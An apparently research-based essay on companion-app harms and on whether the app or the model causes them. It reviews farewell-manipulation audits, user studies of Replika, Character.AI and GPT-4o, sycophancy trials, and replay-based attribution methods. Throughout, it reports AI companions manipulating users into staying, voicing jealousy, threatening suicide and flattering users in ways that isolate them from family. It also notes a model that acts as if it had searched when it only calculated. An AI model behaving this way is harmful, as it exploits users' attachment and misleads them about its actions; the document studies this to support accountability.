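A daily reward would work the same way with any model behind the app, or with none, so it belongs more clearly to the app layer than a notification in a character's voice does. The audit recorded which features existed but did not measure how often they brought people back.

A notification in a character's voice can have several causes at once. Chen and Hiniker (2026), in *Breaking Up is Hard to Do*, interviewed 16 young adults who had dated AI companions. One woman's companion on Character.AI had become jealous when she mentioned her real-life boyfriend. When she visited the boyfriend's city, she got notifications asking why she was with someone else and claiming "I could be better." The operator's software sent them, but the jealousy could have come from the persona, the model or the earlier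 conversation. Turning off notifications would have stopped these alerts, but the character would have been just as possessive when she next opened the app.

### What companions reply to a goodbye

Farewell messages are less clearly an app feature. The model generates a reply to a user's goodbye as it does to any other message, so the company may not have built anything specifically for goodbyes.

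De Freitas, Oğuz-Uğuralp and Kaan-Uğuralp (2025), in *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, first measured how often people say goodbye to chatbots. Users did so in 11.5% of conversations on the wellness app Flourish and 23.2% on Cleverbot, an older chatbot. In very long conversations the rate passed 50%. The researchers then audited six popular apps, with GPT-4o playing the user. After four exchanges of small talk, the simulated user sent a farewell such as "I think I'll log off now", and two of the researchers classified the reply. They collected 200 replies per app, 1,200 in all.

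PolyBuzz gave a manipulative reply to 59% of farewells, Talkie to 57%, Replika to 31%, Character.AI to 26.5% and Chai to 13.5%. Flourish gave none. The study's overall figure of 37.4% excludes Flourish and would fall to about 31% with it included. Most conversations contain no goodbye, so a much smaller share of all conversations end with a manipulative reply. Multiplying the 37.4% by the farewell rates above gives roughly 4% to 9%, though the numbers come from different apps.

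Rauh and colleagues tried a stronger trigger on their five apps by announcing that they were going to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character begged the user not to go, and Replika's asked what was making the user want to cancel "our chats". HiWaifu's character made a slightly guilt-inducing remark and walked away, while Paradot sent a picture of the character with a blank expression. These are only examples, with one message per app, but only Replika was also in the larger farewell audit, so they suggest that the behaviour extends beyond the apps in that audit.

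### What the differences between apps prove

Flourish belongs to a public benefit corporation, a company with a stated social purpose, and De Freitas and colleagues take its result as support for the view that design intent shapes how an app behaves. The result shows that a companion app can let people leave, but it can't show why this one does, because the apps also differ in their models, prompts and characters. The researchers leave open whether model optimisation, developers' prompts or fine-tuning produces the manipulative replies.

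The researchers also accessed the apps in different ways. On PolyBuzz, Talkie and Character.AI, they talked to randomly chosen popular characters, some of which may have been clingy because their creators wrote them that way. They made a new profile for each Replika conversation and used APIs for Chai and Flourish.

Chai has described its training and selection for engagement in more detail than most of its competitors, yet it had the lowest rate of the five apps with manipulative replies. That fits poorly with the idea that companies tuned these replies to keep people talking. Another explanation is that the model has learned from fiction, where lovers often protest at parting, and writes such a scene unless something stops it. Training can change how a model handles goodbyes, since one of Meta's experimental models learned to say goodbye to people who weren't leaving.

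A man in Chen and Hiniker's study had a companion that ran on ChatGPT. When he said he was tired of studying, its reply raised the possibility that he would stop talking to it once life got better. Needy messages like this can therefore appear outside dedicated companion apps, though his own instructions may have encouraged this one.

### How long people stayed and how they felt

To measure the effect of the replies, De Freitas and colleagues had 1,161 adults chat for 15 minutes with a companion based on GPT-4 and then send a farewell. The app answered with either a neutral reply or one of five manipulative replies taken from the audit. Participants could leave at once or stay for up to ten more minutes. Every group had the same model and the same kind of earlier conversation, so the differences between groups come from the reply.

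In a separate experiment, 1,137 people read a short exchange ending in one of these replies and rated, on a 100-point scale, how likely they would be to stop using such an app. The last column below gives their ratings.

| Reply to the goodbye | Share of manipulative replies in the audit | Time stayed | Further messages | Intention to quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral | – | 16 seconds | 0.2 | 46 |
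| Hook ("I want to say one more thing") | 15.5% | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 43 |
| Physical restraint ("Grabs you by the arm") | 13.4% | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 74 |
| Pressure to answer ("Wait, what?") | 19.8% | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 60 |
| Leaving too soon ("You're leaving already?") | 34.2% | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 48 |
| Emotional neglect ("I exist solely for you") | 21.1% | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 70 |

A sixth tactic, carrying on as if the user had not said goodbye, made up 3.2% of the manipulative replies in the audit and was not part of the experiments. The shares add up to 107%, presumably because some replies used more than one tactic.

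All five replies kept people longer than the neutral one. The study's headline figure, an increase in engagement of up to 14 times, refers to the number of messages sent after the hook. It is so large partly because people who got the neutral reply sent almost none. The hook added less than a minute and a half to the time people stayed. Participants said goodbye because they were instructed to, so the experiment did not test how someone who needed to leave would respond.

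Much of the extra conversation consisted of people trying to leave. The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants had written again after a manipulative reply, and 75.4% of those participants said again that they were leaving. Many were polite, including one who, after several pleading messages, told the chatbot to take care of itself too.

The hook seems to have kept people chatting by making them curious, not by making them expect to enjoy it. In a further experiment with 1,160 adults, those who got the hook after a 15-minute chat rated their curiosity at 68 out of 100, against 52 for those who got the neutral reply. Both groups rated their expected enjoyment at about 57. After the other tactics, anger helped explain why people sent more messages, but not why they stayed longer. Harvard VPAL's *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions* (2026), a later summary of the research,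 adds that curiosity has less effect on people who think they are being deliberately manipulated.

The hook worked equally well after 5 minutes of conversation and after 15, but this is little evidence of how it would affect someone who has talked to the same character for a year. *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026) predicts that such tactics will work better on more attached users, who have more at stake when the companion simulates distress. The difference may show in guilt, which played no detectable part in the experiments but which people in long relationships with a companion often mention. Knox and colleagues cite reports of Replika users who felt guilt and shame at "abandoning" a companion by deleting an account or leaving it idle.

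Namvarpour, Chang and Razi (2026), in *A Responsive Present, a Shared Past, a Social Other*, found similar accounts in Reddit posts that a classifier judged likely to be by teenagers. One user said a character acted upset whenever they told it they would be away. Another felt guilty about pursuing someone at school because it seemed to hurt the chatbot, despite knowing the chatbot wasn't real. In the most extreme case in Chen and Hiniker's study, a companion on Character.AI threatened to kill itself when a woman tried to end their relationship. Another user had created the character and based it on a mentally ill figure from a book. The woman said the threat scared her a lot and that she was afraid to try another AI relationship.

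These accounts are good evidence that a companion's reaction to absence can distress people, but they come from volunteers and people who chose to post, so they cannot show how often it does. The experiments establish cause and effect, but only for a minute or two of extra conversation and for feelings immediately afterwards. They did not track participants' loneliness, sleep or relationships. An extra 80 seconds is a trivial harm if it happens once. Researchers would need to measure wellbeing, not just time spent, to learn whether it matters when it happens every night at bedtime.

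### Do reminders serve the user?

The companies can argue that a companion that remembers an exam and asks how it went does what a friend would do. One woman told Chen and Hiniker that when her companion brought up a small detail from days earlier, she felt it had truly remembered her. De Freitas and colleagues cite their earlier finding that companions can relieve loneliness. If that is right, a message that brings a lonely person back might help them.

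This argument is reasonable for something like Project Omni, with its single cheerful follow-up. The farewell experiments do not refute it, because they tested pleas to stay rather than friendly messages the next day. The argument is much weaker for Linky, because a company confident that people wanted its notifications would have less reason to pay them to turn notifications on and no good reason to make notifications hard to turn off. It also fails for manipulative goodbyes, because people stayed longer without expecting to enjoy it more.

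Companies have some commercial reason to remove the crudest replies, which made people more inclined to quit. But the hook kept people longest without significantly raising their intention to quit, so a company that tracks only time spent and cancellations would see no problem with it. Conflict can also bring in revenue. One woman's companion on the app BIMOBIMO would angrily block her after arguments, and she used up her daily free messages trying to win him back, then had to pay for more.

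Retention figures alone would not show whether notifications are good for users. A company could test this by turning notifications off for a random group of users and asking both groups some weeks later how they were sleeping, how lonely they felt and whether they had wanted the messages.

Some laws now require break reminders, which use the same kind of prompt, triggered by a timer, to suggest that the user stop for a while. But if the user then tells Leo about the break and Leo answers "You're leaving already?", the model's reply could undo the reminder's effect. A test of the reminder would miss this unless it included the character's response to the goodbye.

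## Studies of real users when one layer changes

The farewell experiment kept the model fixed and changed a single reply, but it followed people for only minutes. Researchers who want to learn how a layer affects people over weeks or months have mostly had to wait for a company to change it.

A natural experiment compares people using a change caused by an outside event, without researchers assigning anyone to a group. If Leo's app switched off romance for everybody one Monday, its users on Sunday and Tuesday would be mostly the same people, so a sudden difference in how they felt would probably come from that change.

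A change to a companion app best separates the effects of product design and model training if the company changes only one of them, on a date unrelated to how users are feeling. It also helps if a similar group of users doesn't get the change, and if someone measures the same people before and after. The changes at Replika, Character.AI and OpenAI each met some but not all of these conditions.

### Replika removes erotic roleplay

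On 3 February 2023 Italy's data protection authority ordered Replika to stop processing Italians' data, citing reports that minors could reach sexual content on the app. The company had 20 days to comply or face a fine of up to €20 million or 4% of its worldwide turnover. It strengthened its age checks and removed erotic roleplay, a paid feature, for users everywhere. Characters that used to reciprocate now answered "let's change the subject". A regulator's order prompted the change, so its timing probably had little to do with users' moods.

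De Freitas, Castelo and colleagues (2024), in *Lessons From an App Update at Replika AI*, collected 12,793 posts written in January and February 2023 on Reddit forums with "replika" in their names. Negative posts rose from about 23 a day before the removal to 141 a day after it. Much of that increase came from a quadrupling of total posts, but the negative share also rose by 11 percentage points and stayed high for nearly a month. That share fell by one point over the same weeks of 2022 and by four points after another Replika update in June 2023, so neither the time of year nor the fact that the app was updated explains the rise.

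The evidence of distress is weaker. A dictionary of phrases such as "I feel alone" matched 4 posts before the removal (0.13%) and 63 after it (0.65%), a fivefold rise from a very small number. The researchers also read 100 posts related to serious mental health effects. Only 34 explicitly mentioned mental health struggles, though 32 of those blamed the changes to Replika. Posts containing the word "refund" rose from 3 to 321, so some of the negativity came from customers angry at losing a feature they had paid for.

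When Replika removed its erotic feature, the app changed, and the model may have changed too. A company can block a subject at the app layer with a filter or an instruction, but De Freitas and colleagues note that Replika may have adjusted its filters several times. Free users, who had never had the erotic feature, also said that their characters' personalities had changed. A new model would explain this, but so would a filter applied to everybody, and we can't tell which it was without the company's release records.

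On 24 March the company let people who had signed up before 1 February return to the earlier version. That reversal could have provided better evidence than the removal if researchers had checked whether distress fell among those who returned, but the Reddit data end in February.

De Freitas and colleagues tested the idea with an imagined update instead. They asked 320 users of companion apps to rate how much they would mourn their original companion on a 100-point scale. The average was 8 if nothing changed, 51 if the companion turned cold, and 39 if it turned cold but the company offered the old version back. In a similar experiment with 302 users, the average mourning rating was 21 for an upgrade that improved the companion's grasp of language and 40 for one that let it fall in love with hundreds of other users at once.

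The researchers' explanation is "identity discontinuity", the feeling that the character is no longer the same one. A survey of Replika users shortly after the removal also linked this feeling to mourning and worse mental health, according to *Can Generative AI Chatbots Emulate Human Connection?* Ru (2026) proposes in *Identity Continuity in Long-Term Embodied AI Relationships* that people judge whether a companion is still itself from how it looks and sounds, how it usually behaves, and the history they share with it. In a companion app, these depend roughly on the interface, on the model and persona together, and on memory, so a fault in any of these layers could make Leo seem like a different character.

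The Replika data also measure the harm of losing a feature, which is different from the effect of having it. People who mourned a companion were evidently attached to it, but we can't infer from their grief whether the attachment had been bad for them, or whether it came from the roleplay, the model's warmth or months of stored memories.

### Character.AI closes open-ended chat to minors

In October 2025, Character.AI announced that minors would lose access to open-ended chat before the end of November. The company was under legal and regulatory pressure after the death of Sewell Setzer III. It first limited minors to two hours of chat a day and then removed their access.

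The ban took away the model, the characters and the stored conversations together, so studying it cannot show which layer caused any effect. But because adults kept the product, a researcher could compare 17-year-olds who lost access with 18-year-olds who did not, since the two groups otherwise differ little. The study would need users' true ages and some measure of their well-being from before November. It would also have to account for teenagers who lied about their age or moved to another app.

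Existing evidence comes mainly from what users wrote. *"Death" of a Chatbot* (Poonsiriwong, Archiwaranguprok and Pataranutaporn, 2026) examines how relationships with companions on Character.AI, Replika and ChatGPT ended. It describes users who received no closure and reported grief comparable to losing a person. These accounts show that losing access can hurt, but a teenager who began sleeping better after the ban would have had little reason to post about it. Barred users may also leave the forum, in which case its posts could understate their distress.

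Character.AI has also changed its models, for example by introducing PipSqueak 2. Anyone comparing its adult users before and after the ban would need to check which model was in use on each date.

### OpenAI withdraws GPT-4o

OpenAI launched GPT-5 on 7 August 2025 (*The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles*, 2026) and removed GPT-4o from ChatGPT. After protests, it brought GPT-4o back for paying users. In early 2026 it announced that API access to GPT-4o would end in February (*Empathy Is Not What Changed*, 2026). OpenAI cannot have removed every version then, because Ibrahim and colleagues' experiments used a November 2024 version of GPT-4o and ran until April 2026.

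Of the three events, this is the closest to a change in the model layer alone. Users kept the same app and accounts, but some felt that a particular individual had gone. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) quotes a user whose companion was called Rui: "Without the 4o, he's not Rui." If Rui's instructions and memories were still in place, the model must have supplied much of what this person recognised as Rui.

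Other users' reactions included both attachment and ordinary complaints about performance. *The GPT-4o Shock Emotional Attachment to AI Models* (2025) collects comments in Japanese and English from just after the switch. One Japanese user wrote that they had lost a friend and cried all morning, while an English-speaking user complained that the new version struggled with reasoning. The comments don't show how common these reactions were among ChatGPT's users.

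Users are also unreliable judges of how two models differ. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (Noshin, Ahmed and Sultana, 2026) draws on 3,600 posts and about 140,000 comments from the r/ChatGPT forum between July and December 2025. One user said that GPT-5 agreed with everything and was terrible for mental health. Another blamed GPT-4o for convincing people they were geniuses. A third remembered the April 2025 release of GPT-4o as objective and later versions as flattering, which is hard to reconcile with OpenAI's account of its April update. Many protesters called the newer models cold, but a clinical assessment of successive GPT models is titled *Empathy Is Not What Changed*.

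Several things besides the model could have affected reactions. The protesters were self-selected, and press coverage may have drawn in more. OpenAI also introduced a router that sent some sensitive conversations to other models, even when the user had selected GPT-4o.

When OpenAI brought GPT-4o back for paying users but not free users, it could have compared how each group's use and well-being changed. Outsiders could not easily have done this. Paying users were probably more attached to the model from the start, so the comparison would also need a baseline for each group. Even then, a fall in distress when GPT-4o returned would not prove that the model was good for people, since dependence would produce the same relief.

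### Thirty disruptions together

*Disrupted Companionship* (Do, Yuan and colleagues, 2026) lists 30 changes that disrupted users' relationships with companions between February 2023 and May 2026. It classes 11 as withdrawals (including GPT-4o's), 4 as model changes behind a companion that stayed available, and 1 (Replika's) as the removal of a feature. The other 14 restricted how much users could talk, what they could talk about or how they could reach the companion.

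For 19 of these events, the researchers analysed about 7.1 million Reddit posts and comments, from 90 days before each change to 14 days after it. They used software to estimate each day's share of posts expressing anxiety, loneliness or suicidal thoughts, among other things. In simplified form, their model for each event was

y = a + b·t + controls + θ·D + ψ·D·t

where y is the day's level of such language, t is the number of days from the change, and D is 0 before the change and 1 from that day on. The term b·t continues the earlier trend. The controls are the same measures taken from forums about films, mental health and Amazon's Alexa, which would pick up a general rise in anxiety. That leaves θ as the sudden jump when the change happened and ψ as the change in the daily trend afterwards.

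For an average event, the odds that a post expressed anxiety rose by 10.1%, stress by 5.8% and suicidal thoughts by 11.5%, though the margin of error for suicidal thoughts includes a slight fall. If 1% of posts had expressed suicidal thoughts before, an 11.5% rise in the odds would bring the share to about 1.11%. Stress then declined over the following days.

Do and colleagues found a larger jump when a change removed or severely restricted something users relied on for the relationship than when it left that thing available. In the first case, the odds of suicidal expression rose by a further factor of 1.46 and those of loneliness by 1.35. Loneliness also rose more when the company offered no help with the transition, such as a way to export old conversations.

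This division does not correspond to which layer changed. The researchers put both Replika's feature removal and GPT-4o's withdrawal in the group with the greater loss, but put the flattering April 2025 update to GPT-4o in the other group. Users' immediate reactions probably depend more on what they can no longer do or recognise than on which layer the company changed. The study could not test this directly because it included so few events of some kinds.

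The averages probably overstate the effect of a typical update, because a change that did not cut off access completely was listed only if it had provoked a documented negative reaction. The language measures are also crude because the software works from short sequences of words. After the roleplay removal, moderators of Replika's forum posted links to suicide hotlines, which the software could count as suicidal expression.

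Few other studies offer stronger evidence of cause and effect. For *Emotional Dependency and Parasocial Grief*, Alcívar Ponce, Zambrano Vélez and colleagues (2026) screened 977 records and found 14 studies of people whose companions had changed or disappeared. Half were purely qualitative and none was a randomised trial, so the review describes grief and separation distress as associated with such changes without claiming causation.

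### What teenagers describe

Namvarpour and colleagues studied how people came to rely on these relationships, which events that end or alter a relationship do not reveal. They used 17,053 quotations from 3,930 Reddit posts. To find the posts, they searched 260 communities and had a language model pick out those that seemed to come from people aged 13 to 17. In a check on 1,000 posts, the model was right about 95% of those it labelled as teenage, but it missed about a quarter of the teenage posts.

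Posters described comfort, practice for real relationships and a place to explore their identity. They also described lost friendships, trouble at school and difficulty stopping. The researchers trace the sense of a mutual relationship to three components:

- **Contingent communication:** the companion answers what the user has just said, at any hour.
- **Relational continuity:** earlier conversations seem to form a shared past.
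- **Perceived subjectivity:** the companion seems to be somebody, with a personality and feelings.

Each component depends on both the product and the model. The model writes the responsive answer, and the app makes it available at 2 a.m. Continuity depends on the memory system and on the model staying recognisable from month to month. The impression of a person comes from the persona, the interface and the model's claims about its feelings.

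The study did not vary any of these, so it cannot show which matters most. The search was designed to favour posts about dependence and distress, so the number of posts on a theme is also a poor guide to how common the problem is among teenagers. The three components are most useful as a list of things to change one at a time.

### Two randomised trials

*How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a randomised trial run for OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab. The 981 participants used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for 28 days and were asked to talk to it for at least five minutes a day. Each was randomly assigned to one of nine groups, which combined three versions of the chatbot with three types of conversation. Because assignment was random, lonelier people should not have been concentrated in one group.

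The chatbot versions were ordinary text, a neutral voice and an engaging voice. The two voice versions had different system prompts, which changed what the chatbot said as well as how it sounded. Some participants talked about anything they liked. Others got a daily prompt that was either personal, such as reflecting on what they were grateful for, or non-personal, such as how historical events shaped technology. The chatbot version is part of the app layer, but the type of conversation belongs to neither layer because it changed what users talked about.

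The differences were small. Loneliness, on a scale from 1 to 4, ended 0.04 points lower with the neutral voice than with text and 0.03 points lower with the engaging voice. Emotional dependence, on a scale from 1 to 5, was 0.07 points lower with the neutral voice and 0.11 points lower with the engaging voice. Personal conversations left people 0.03 points lonelier than open-ended ones but 0.06 points less dependent. The advantages of voice shrank among people who used it longest, and heavy users of the neutral voice socialised less than heavy users of text.

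These figures compare people who spent equal time with the chatbot, which partly undoes the randomisation because the version affected how long people used it. They averaged 4.4 minutes a day with text and 6.2 with the engaging voice. Someone who talked for ten minutes by text may therefore have been keener than someone who talked for ten minutes by voice, so matching on time compares somewhat different kinds of people.

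The trial's best-known result comes from a comparison that was not randomised. People who used the chatbot more each day ended up lonelier, more dependent and less sociable. The researchers controlled for how people had scored at the start, but someone whose life got worse during the month might have turned to the chatbot more. Loneliness and socialising both fell slightly across the whole trial, but every group used a chatbot, so the researchers could not tell whether the season was responsible.

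The 981 people were the final set of participants, so the comparison could be biased if dropout rates differed between groups. They averaged 5.3 minutes a day, about two and a half hours over the month, and 71.5% had never used a companion app. The trial therefore provides little evidence about people who spend every evening with an AI companion.

Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week experiment tested one behaviour more cleanly. The 1,364 participants had a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or none. Those with a chatbot held 12 conversations with it on personal topics they picked from a list of 16. The researchers chose topics on which uncritical support could do some harm, such as ending a friendship or neglecting sleep. All three chatbots ran on the same version of GPT-4o and differed only in their instructions and in the processing around the model. None remembered earlier conversations.

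By the end, people with the sycophantic chatbot were nearly as inclined to ask it for advice as to ask friends and family. The gap was 0.37 points smaller, on a seven-point scale, than for people with the neutral chatbot. Users of the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social lives, but they spent no less time with other people and felt no less understood by them. In the chatbot groups, 15.7% of people did not complete all 12 sessions, and 10% of the group without a chatbot did not complete both surveys. Dropout did not differ detectably between conditions.

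The finding that human contact feels more effortful comes from a separate experiment in which 592 people each had one conversation about a personal problem. Compared with the neutral group, those who had talked to the sycophantic chatbot expected to need more effort to make a friend, relative or partner understand the same problem. The difference was 0.18 standard deviations, so the average person in the sycophantic group expected more effort than about 57% of the neutral group. These were predictions, and the researchers did not check how the real conversations went.

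The neutral chatbot also needed a second model call to remove validating language, because GPT-4o tends to validate people without being told to. An ordinary app running GPT-4o would probably fall between the two versions in how much it validates people, so the experiment may overstate the effect of adding a sycophantic prompt to an existing app.

Since the weights never changed, the experiment is good evidence that an operator's instructions alone can affect how people regard their friends and family. It does not show that the app layer is the usual source of sycophancy. Users read only the reply, so "Of course she's jealous" should have the same effect whether it came from a prompt or from the model's training. The experiment measures how sycophancy affects people, and finding its source in a particular app takes a different test.

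| Evidence | What varied | What stayed the same | Other possible explanations |
|---|---|---|---|
| De Freitas and colleagues on Replika | App layer, possibly the model too | The users' accounts | Repeated filter changes, anger over payments, who chose to post |
| Poonsiriwong and colleagues on endings, including at Character.AI | Access, features or model, depending on the case | Nothing held fixed by design | Self-selection, no measure of benefits |
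| Lai on GPT-4o | Model layer | Broadly, the ChatGPT app | Other changes at launch, protesters' self-selection |
| Do and colleagues on 19 events | Either layer, or access to both | Depends on the event | Choice of controversial events, crude language measures |
| Namvarpour and colleagues on teenagers | Nothing | Nothing | Self-reports, inferred ages, a search aimed at problems |
| Fang and colleagues' trial | Prompt and voice; separately, the topic | GPT-4o | Adjustment for time spent, self-reports, possible uneven dropout |
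| Ibrahim and colleagues' three-week trial | Instructions and processing around the model | GPT-4o version, absence of memory | Self-reports, topics limited to a list designed to make flattery risky |

Neither trial included persistent memory or a romantic persona. Neither gave people different models inside the same app, which would test the model layer most directly. Companies could run such comparisons on their own users, as Chai did with its reward models.

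## How an investigator can test which layer caused a harm

In a replay test, an investigator rebuilds everything the model received before it gave a harmful reply and sees how often it gives such a reply again. They can then change one part of the set-up and repeat the test to measure how much that part contributed. The test starts partway through the conversation because the investigator cannot give the same person a different app and start over.

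### Rebuilding one turn

Suppose that, after months of chats, our user writes, "I told my sister I'm not coming on Sunday. You're all I need." Leo answers, "Good. She was never going to understand us." The user stops seeing their sister.

To replay this turn, the investigator restores the model version, the system prompt, Leo's persona, the recent conversation and the memories the app had inserted. They also restore the settings, including how much randomness the model used and any filter or reward model that chose among its replies. They then send the same message many times, perhaps 1,000, because a model chooses its words partly at random and one new reply would prove little. Before starting, they write down what counts as harmful, and whoever judges the replies by that rule should not know which set-up produced each one.

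An investigator also needs a rule for choosing which turn to test, or each side will pick the one that suits it. Weilnhammer, Hou and colleagues (2026), in *A clinically validated framework for auditing AI chatbot behavior*, studied conversations between nine chatbots and simulated users with conditions such as depression or psychosis. They chose the first reply in a conversation that scored at least 7 out of 10 for concerning behaviour. For that turn, they generated two new replies, one to the user's original message and one to a calmer version of it. The calmer message led to much less concerning replies.

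Generating a new reply to the original message was important because the investigator picks a turn for its bad reply, and a second attempt will usually be better even if nothing has changed. If the investigator compared Leo's logged reply with one from a new model, they would credit the new model with an improvement that was partly luck. A fair comparison uses many new replies from the original set-up and many from the altered one.

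Each alteration must change only one thing. *RealCompanion* (2026), which tests how models use long records of real conversations, reports that changing the heading alone shifted the models' use of memory by 10 to 14 percentage points. An investigator who deletes both Leo's notes and the heading "Relevant memories" has therefore made two changes. It would be better to keep the heading and empty the list, then test the heading separately. Bensal and colleagues likewise varied the content of the memories and the wording of the prompt separately in their experiments with MIST.

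The investigator also has to choose between reusing the notes the app retrieved that day and having the memory system search again. *Reasoning Provenance for Autonomous AI Agents* (2026) makes a similar distinction for software agents. Its "mock" replay gives a new model the recorded results of earlier tool calls, while its "live" replay runs the original plan on current systems, which may have changed. When testing a companion's model, reusing the recorded notes is safer. To test the retrieval step, the investigator needs a copy of the whole memory store from that day.

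### Checking the reconstruction

OpenAI uses a form of replay to predict how a new model will behave after release. In *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*, Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) took real ChatGPT conversations, cut each one off after a user's message, and had the new model write the next reply. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases. Across 60 combinations of model and type of misbehaviour, the predicted and actual rates correlated at 0.91 on a logarithmic scale, and most predictions were within a factor of two to five of the actual rate.

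The largest error for GPT-5.4 concerned "calculator hacking", in which the model uses its web browser as a calculator while acting as though it had searched for something. The replay predicted 1.7 cases per 100,000 replies, but the actual rate was 35.2. To find out why, the researchers also used GPT-5.4 to replay conversations from its own release, so any difference from the actual rate had to come from the reconstruction. Most of the large errors came from the reconstruction, and the researchers calculate that the worst remaining error would have been about 2.5-fold if the reconstruction had been perfect.

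An investigator should run the same check before changing anything. One logged reply from Leo isn't enough to give a rate for this exact message, but the operator may have logs of similar messages from the same week to compare with. If the original model is available, the investigator can also calculate how likely it was to write Leo's exact words in the rebuilt set-up. If those words are far less likely than the replies the set-up normally produces, the set-up is probably missing something, such as a note or an instruction.

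The date matters as much as the model's name. Williams and colleagues found that rates of most types of misbehaviour varied more from week to week within one release than between one release and the next. Changes to the system prompt may explain part of the weekly variation.

A replay can test only the parts that affect what the chatbot writes. Testing whether a notification at 2 a.m. kept the user awake, or whether a daily reward brought them back, requires experiments on users.

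### An invented example with two causes

Suppose the investigator suspects both the model, which an update had made more sycophantic, and the memory system, which had stored the user's complaints about their sister. Because the two may affect each other, the investigator needs to test all four combinations of the model before and after the update, with and without the stored complaints. The numbers below are invented.

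| Model | Memory | Harmful replies |
|---|---|---|
| Earlier, less sycophantic version | Empty | 2% |
| Sycophantic version | Empty | 6% |
| Earlier, less sycophantic version | User's notes | 5% |
| Sycophantic version | User's notes | 30% |

With neither cause present, 2% of replies are harmful. With both, 30% are, an excess of 28 percentage points. The sycophantic model adds 4 points by itself and memory adds 3. If the effects simply added up, the rate with both would be 9%. The other 21 points are the interaction effect:

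I = r_both − r_model − r_memory + r_neither = 30 − 6 − 5 + 2 = 21

Three-quarters of the excess appears only when a model that tends to agree also has a grievance to agree with. Such interactions don't always occur. Chai's test of a chat model and a reward model found almost no interaction between their effects on conversation length.

The investigator can also calculate what share of harmful replies each repair would prevent. Emptying the memory lowers the rate from 30% to 6%, which prevents 24 of every 30 harmful replies, or 80%. Restoring the earlier model lowers it to 5%, which prevents 25 of every 30, or 83%. These shares add up to 163% because 21 of every 30 harmful replies need both causes, so either repair prevents them and the sum counts them twice. Making both repairs prevents 28 of every 30, or 93%.

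In the product the user had, either company could have prevented at least 80% of the harmful replies. Yet each could quote an accurate figure, taken from a different version of the product, that seems to clear it. The model developer could point out that its model added only 4 points when memory was empty, and the app operator could point out that memory added only 3 points with the better model.

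The size of an interaction also depends on whether it is measured in percentage points or ratios. The sycophantic model alone triples the baseline rate, and memory alone multiplies it by 2.5. If the effects multiplied, the rate with both would be 15%, so the actual rate of 30% shows an interaction in ratios too, at twice the expected rate. If the actual rate had been 15%, there would have been an interaction of 6 percentage points but none in ratios. Percentage points are usually more useful here because each point is one more harmful reply per hundred.

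An interaction is harder to measure precisely than a single rate because it is calculated from four rates, each with its own random error. With 1,000 replies per combination, the 95% margin of error on the 21-point interaction is about 3.6 points either way. With 100 replies per combination, the margin is about 11 points, so the interaction could be as small as 10 points or as large as 32.

### Sharing out the interaction

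A court or an insurer may still want one number for each cause. The best-known way to calculate it is the Shapley value, which the economist Lloyd Shapley devised to divide the gains of a joint effort. The investigator adds the causes one at a time, in every possible order, and records how much the harm increases with each addition. Each cause's share is the average increase it produces over all the orders.

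There are only two orders here. If sycophancy arrives first, it raises the rate from 2% to 6% and gets 4 points, and memory then raises it from 6% to 30% and gets 24. If memory arrives first, it gets 3 points and sycophancy gets 25. The averages are

model: ½ × (4 + 25) = 14.5 points

memory: ½ × (24 + 3) = 13.5 points

Together they make exactly 28. With two causes, the method amounts to giving each its own effect plus half the interaction, 10.5 points.

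This rule is appealing because the shares always add up to the total, causes that contribute equally get equal shares, and a cause that never changes anything gets nothing. But halving the interaction is only a convention. The four rates don't show that half of the 21 points came from the model, because all of those replies needed both causes.

Other conventions divide the excess differently. Dividing it in proportion to the separate effects, 4 to 3, would give the model 16 points and memory 12. Following the order of events would give memory 24 points if the operator had added it to an app already running the sycophantic model. Someone who thinks the operator should have tested the combination before launch may prefer this last rule, but that is a judgement about the operator's duty, which can't be settled by a replay.

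The shares also depend on how the investigator counts the parts. Suppose memory has an effect only when the app supplies both the notes and a heading with an instruction to use them. If the investigator counts the notes and the heading as separate causes, three causes now share the 21 points equally. The model's share falls from 14.5 points to 11, and the notes and the heading get 8.5 each, or 17 together, even though the product and its four measured rates haven't changed. A company could therefore reduce its share by arguing that the other company's contribution should be split into more parts.

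*Operational Agency* (Mukherjee and Chang, 2026) proposes a causal graph for tracing culpability and dividing it among developers, fine-tuners, deployers and users. Agreeing on the graph in advance would stop the parties from changing the list of causes once they knew the results, but investigators would still need tests to measure the size of each effect.

For most practical purposes, the original four rates are more informative than the Shapley shares because they show what each repair would achieve. An operator needs to know this when deciding whether to empty the memory.

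### From a rate to one person

In the example, removing memory reduces harmful replies by 80%. If memory never makes a reply safer, there is an 80% chance that Leo's logged reply would have been harmless without it. If memory sometimes makes replies safer, the chance is higher. But the reply may still have been harmful without memory, and its wording would not show this. Whether 80% is enough depends on the legal standard of proof.

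Harmful replies also don't always harm the user. Suppose the user sent 50 messages like this one and the replies were independent of one another. They would get about 15 harmful replies with both causes present and about 3 without memory, but even without memory the chance of getting at least one would be 95%. Removing memory might have prevented most of the damage if it came from months of repetition, but it probably would not have saved the relationship with the sister if a single cruel sentence was enough to end it. The replay cannot show which is true, so the investigator needs evidence about the person, such as messages to friends, medical records and what else was happening at the time. Weilnhammer and colleagues likewise say that their method is for auditing models, not for predicting the risk to individuals.

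A different reply would also have changed what the user said next. If Leo had answered, "Are you sure? You were looking forward to Sunday", the user might have reconsidered, or become angry and closed the app. Weilnhammer and colleagues tested this by replacing the first concerning reply with a safer one and letting the simulated conversation continue. The chatbot's later replies were less concerning for at least five turns. The effect was modest, about 0.41 points on a ten-point scale, but it did not detectably fade. Replaying a single turn misses this kind of effect. Continuing the conversation captures some of it, but relies on a model's prediction of what the user would have written.

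Williams and colleagues found no meaningful improvement in early tests when they simulated several turns. That is reassuring for estimating average rates across ordinary ChatGPT traffic, as they set out to do, but much less so for a relationship that developed over hundreds of conversations.

The same problem applies to everything before the chosen turn. A better model inserted at turn 400 would still be responding to a conversation that contains 399 turns of the old model's flattery. The stored notes may contain opinions that the old model encouraged, so some of the effect that the test attributes to memory may have begun with the model. Replaying several turns, including some from the first weeks, would help show whether it did. If the model was already siding against the sister before the app had stored anything about her, memory cannot have started the pattern.

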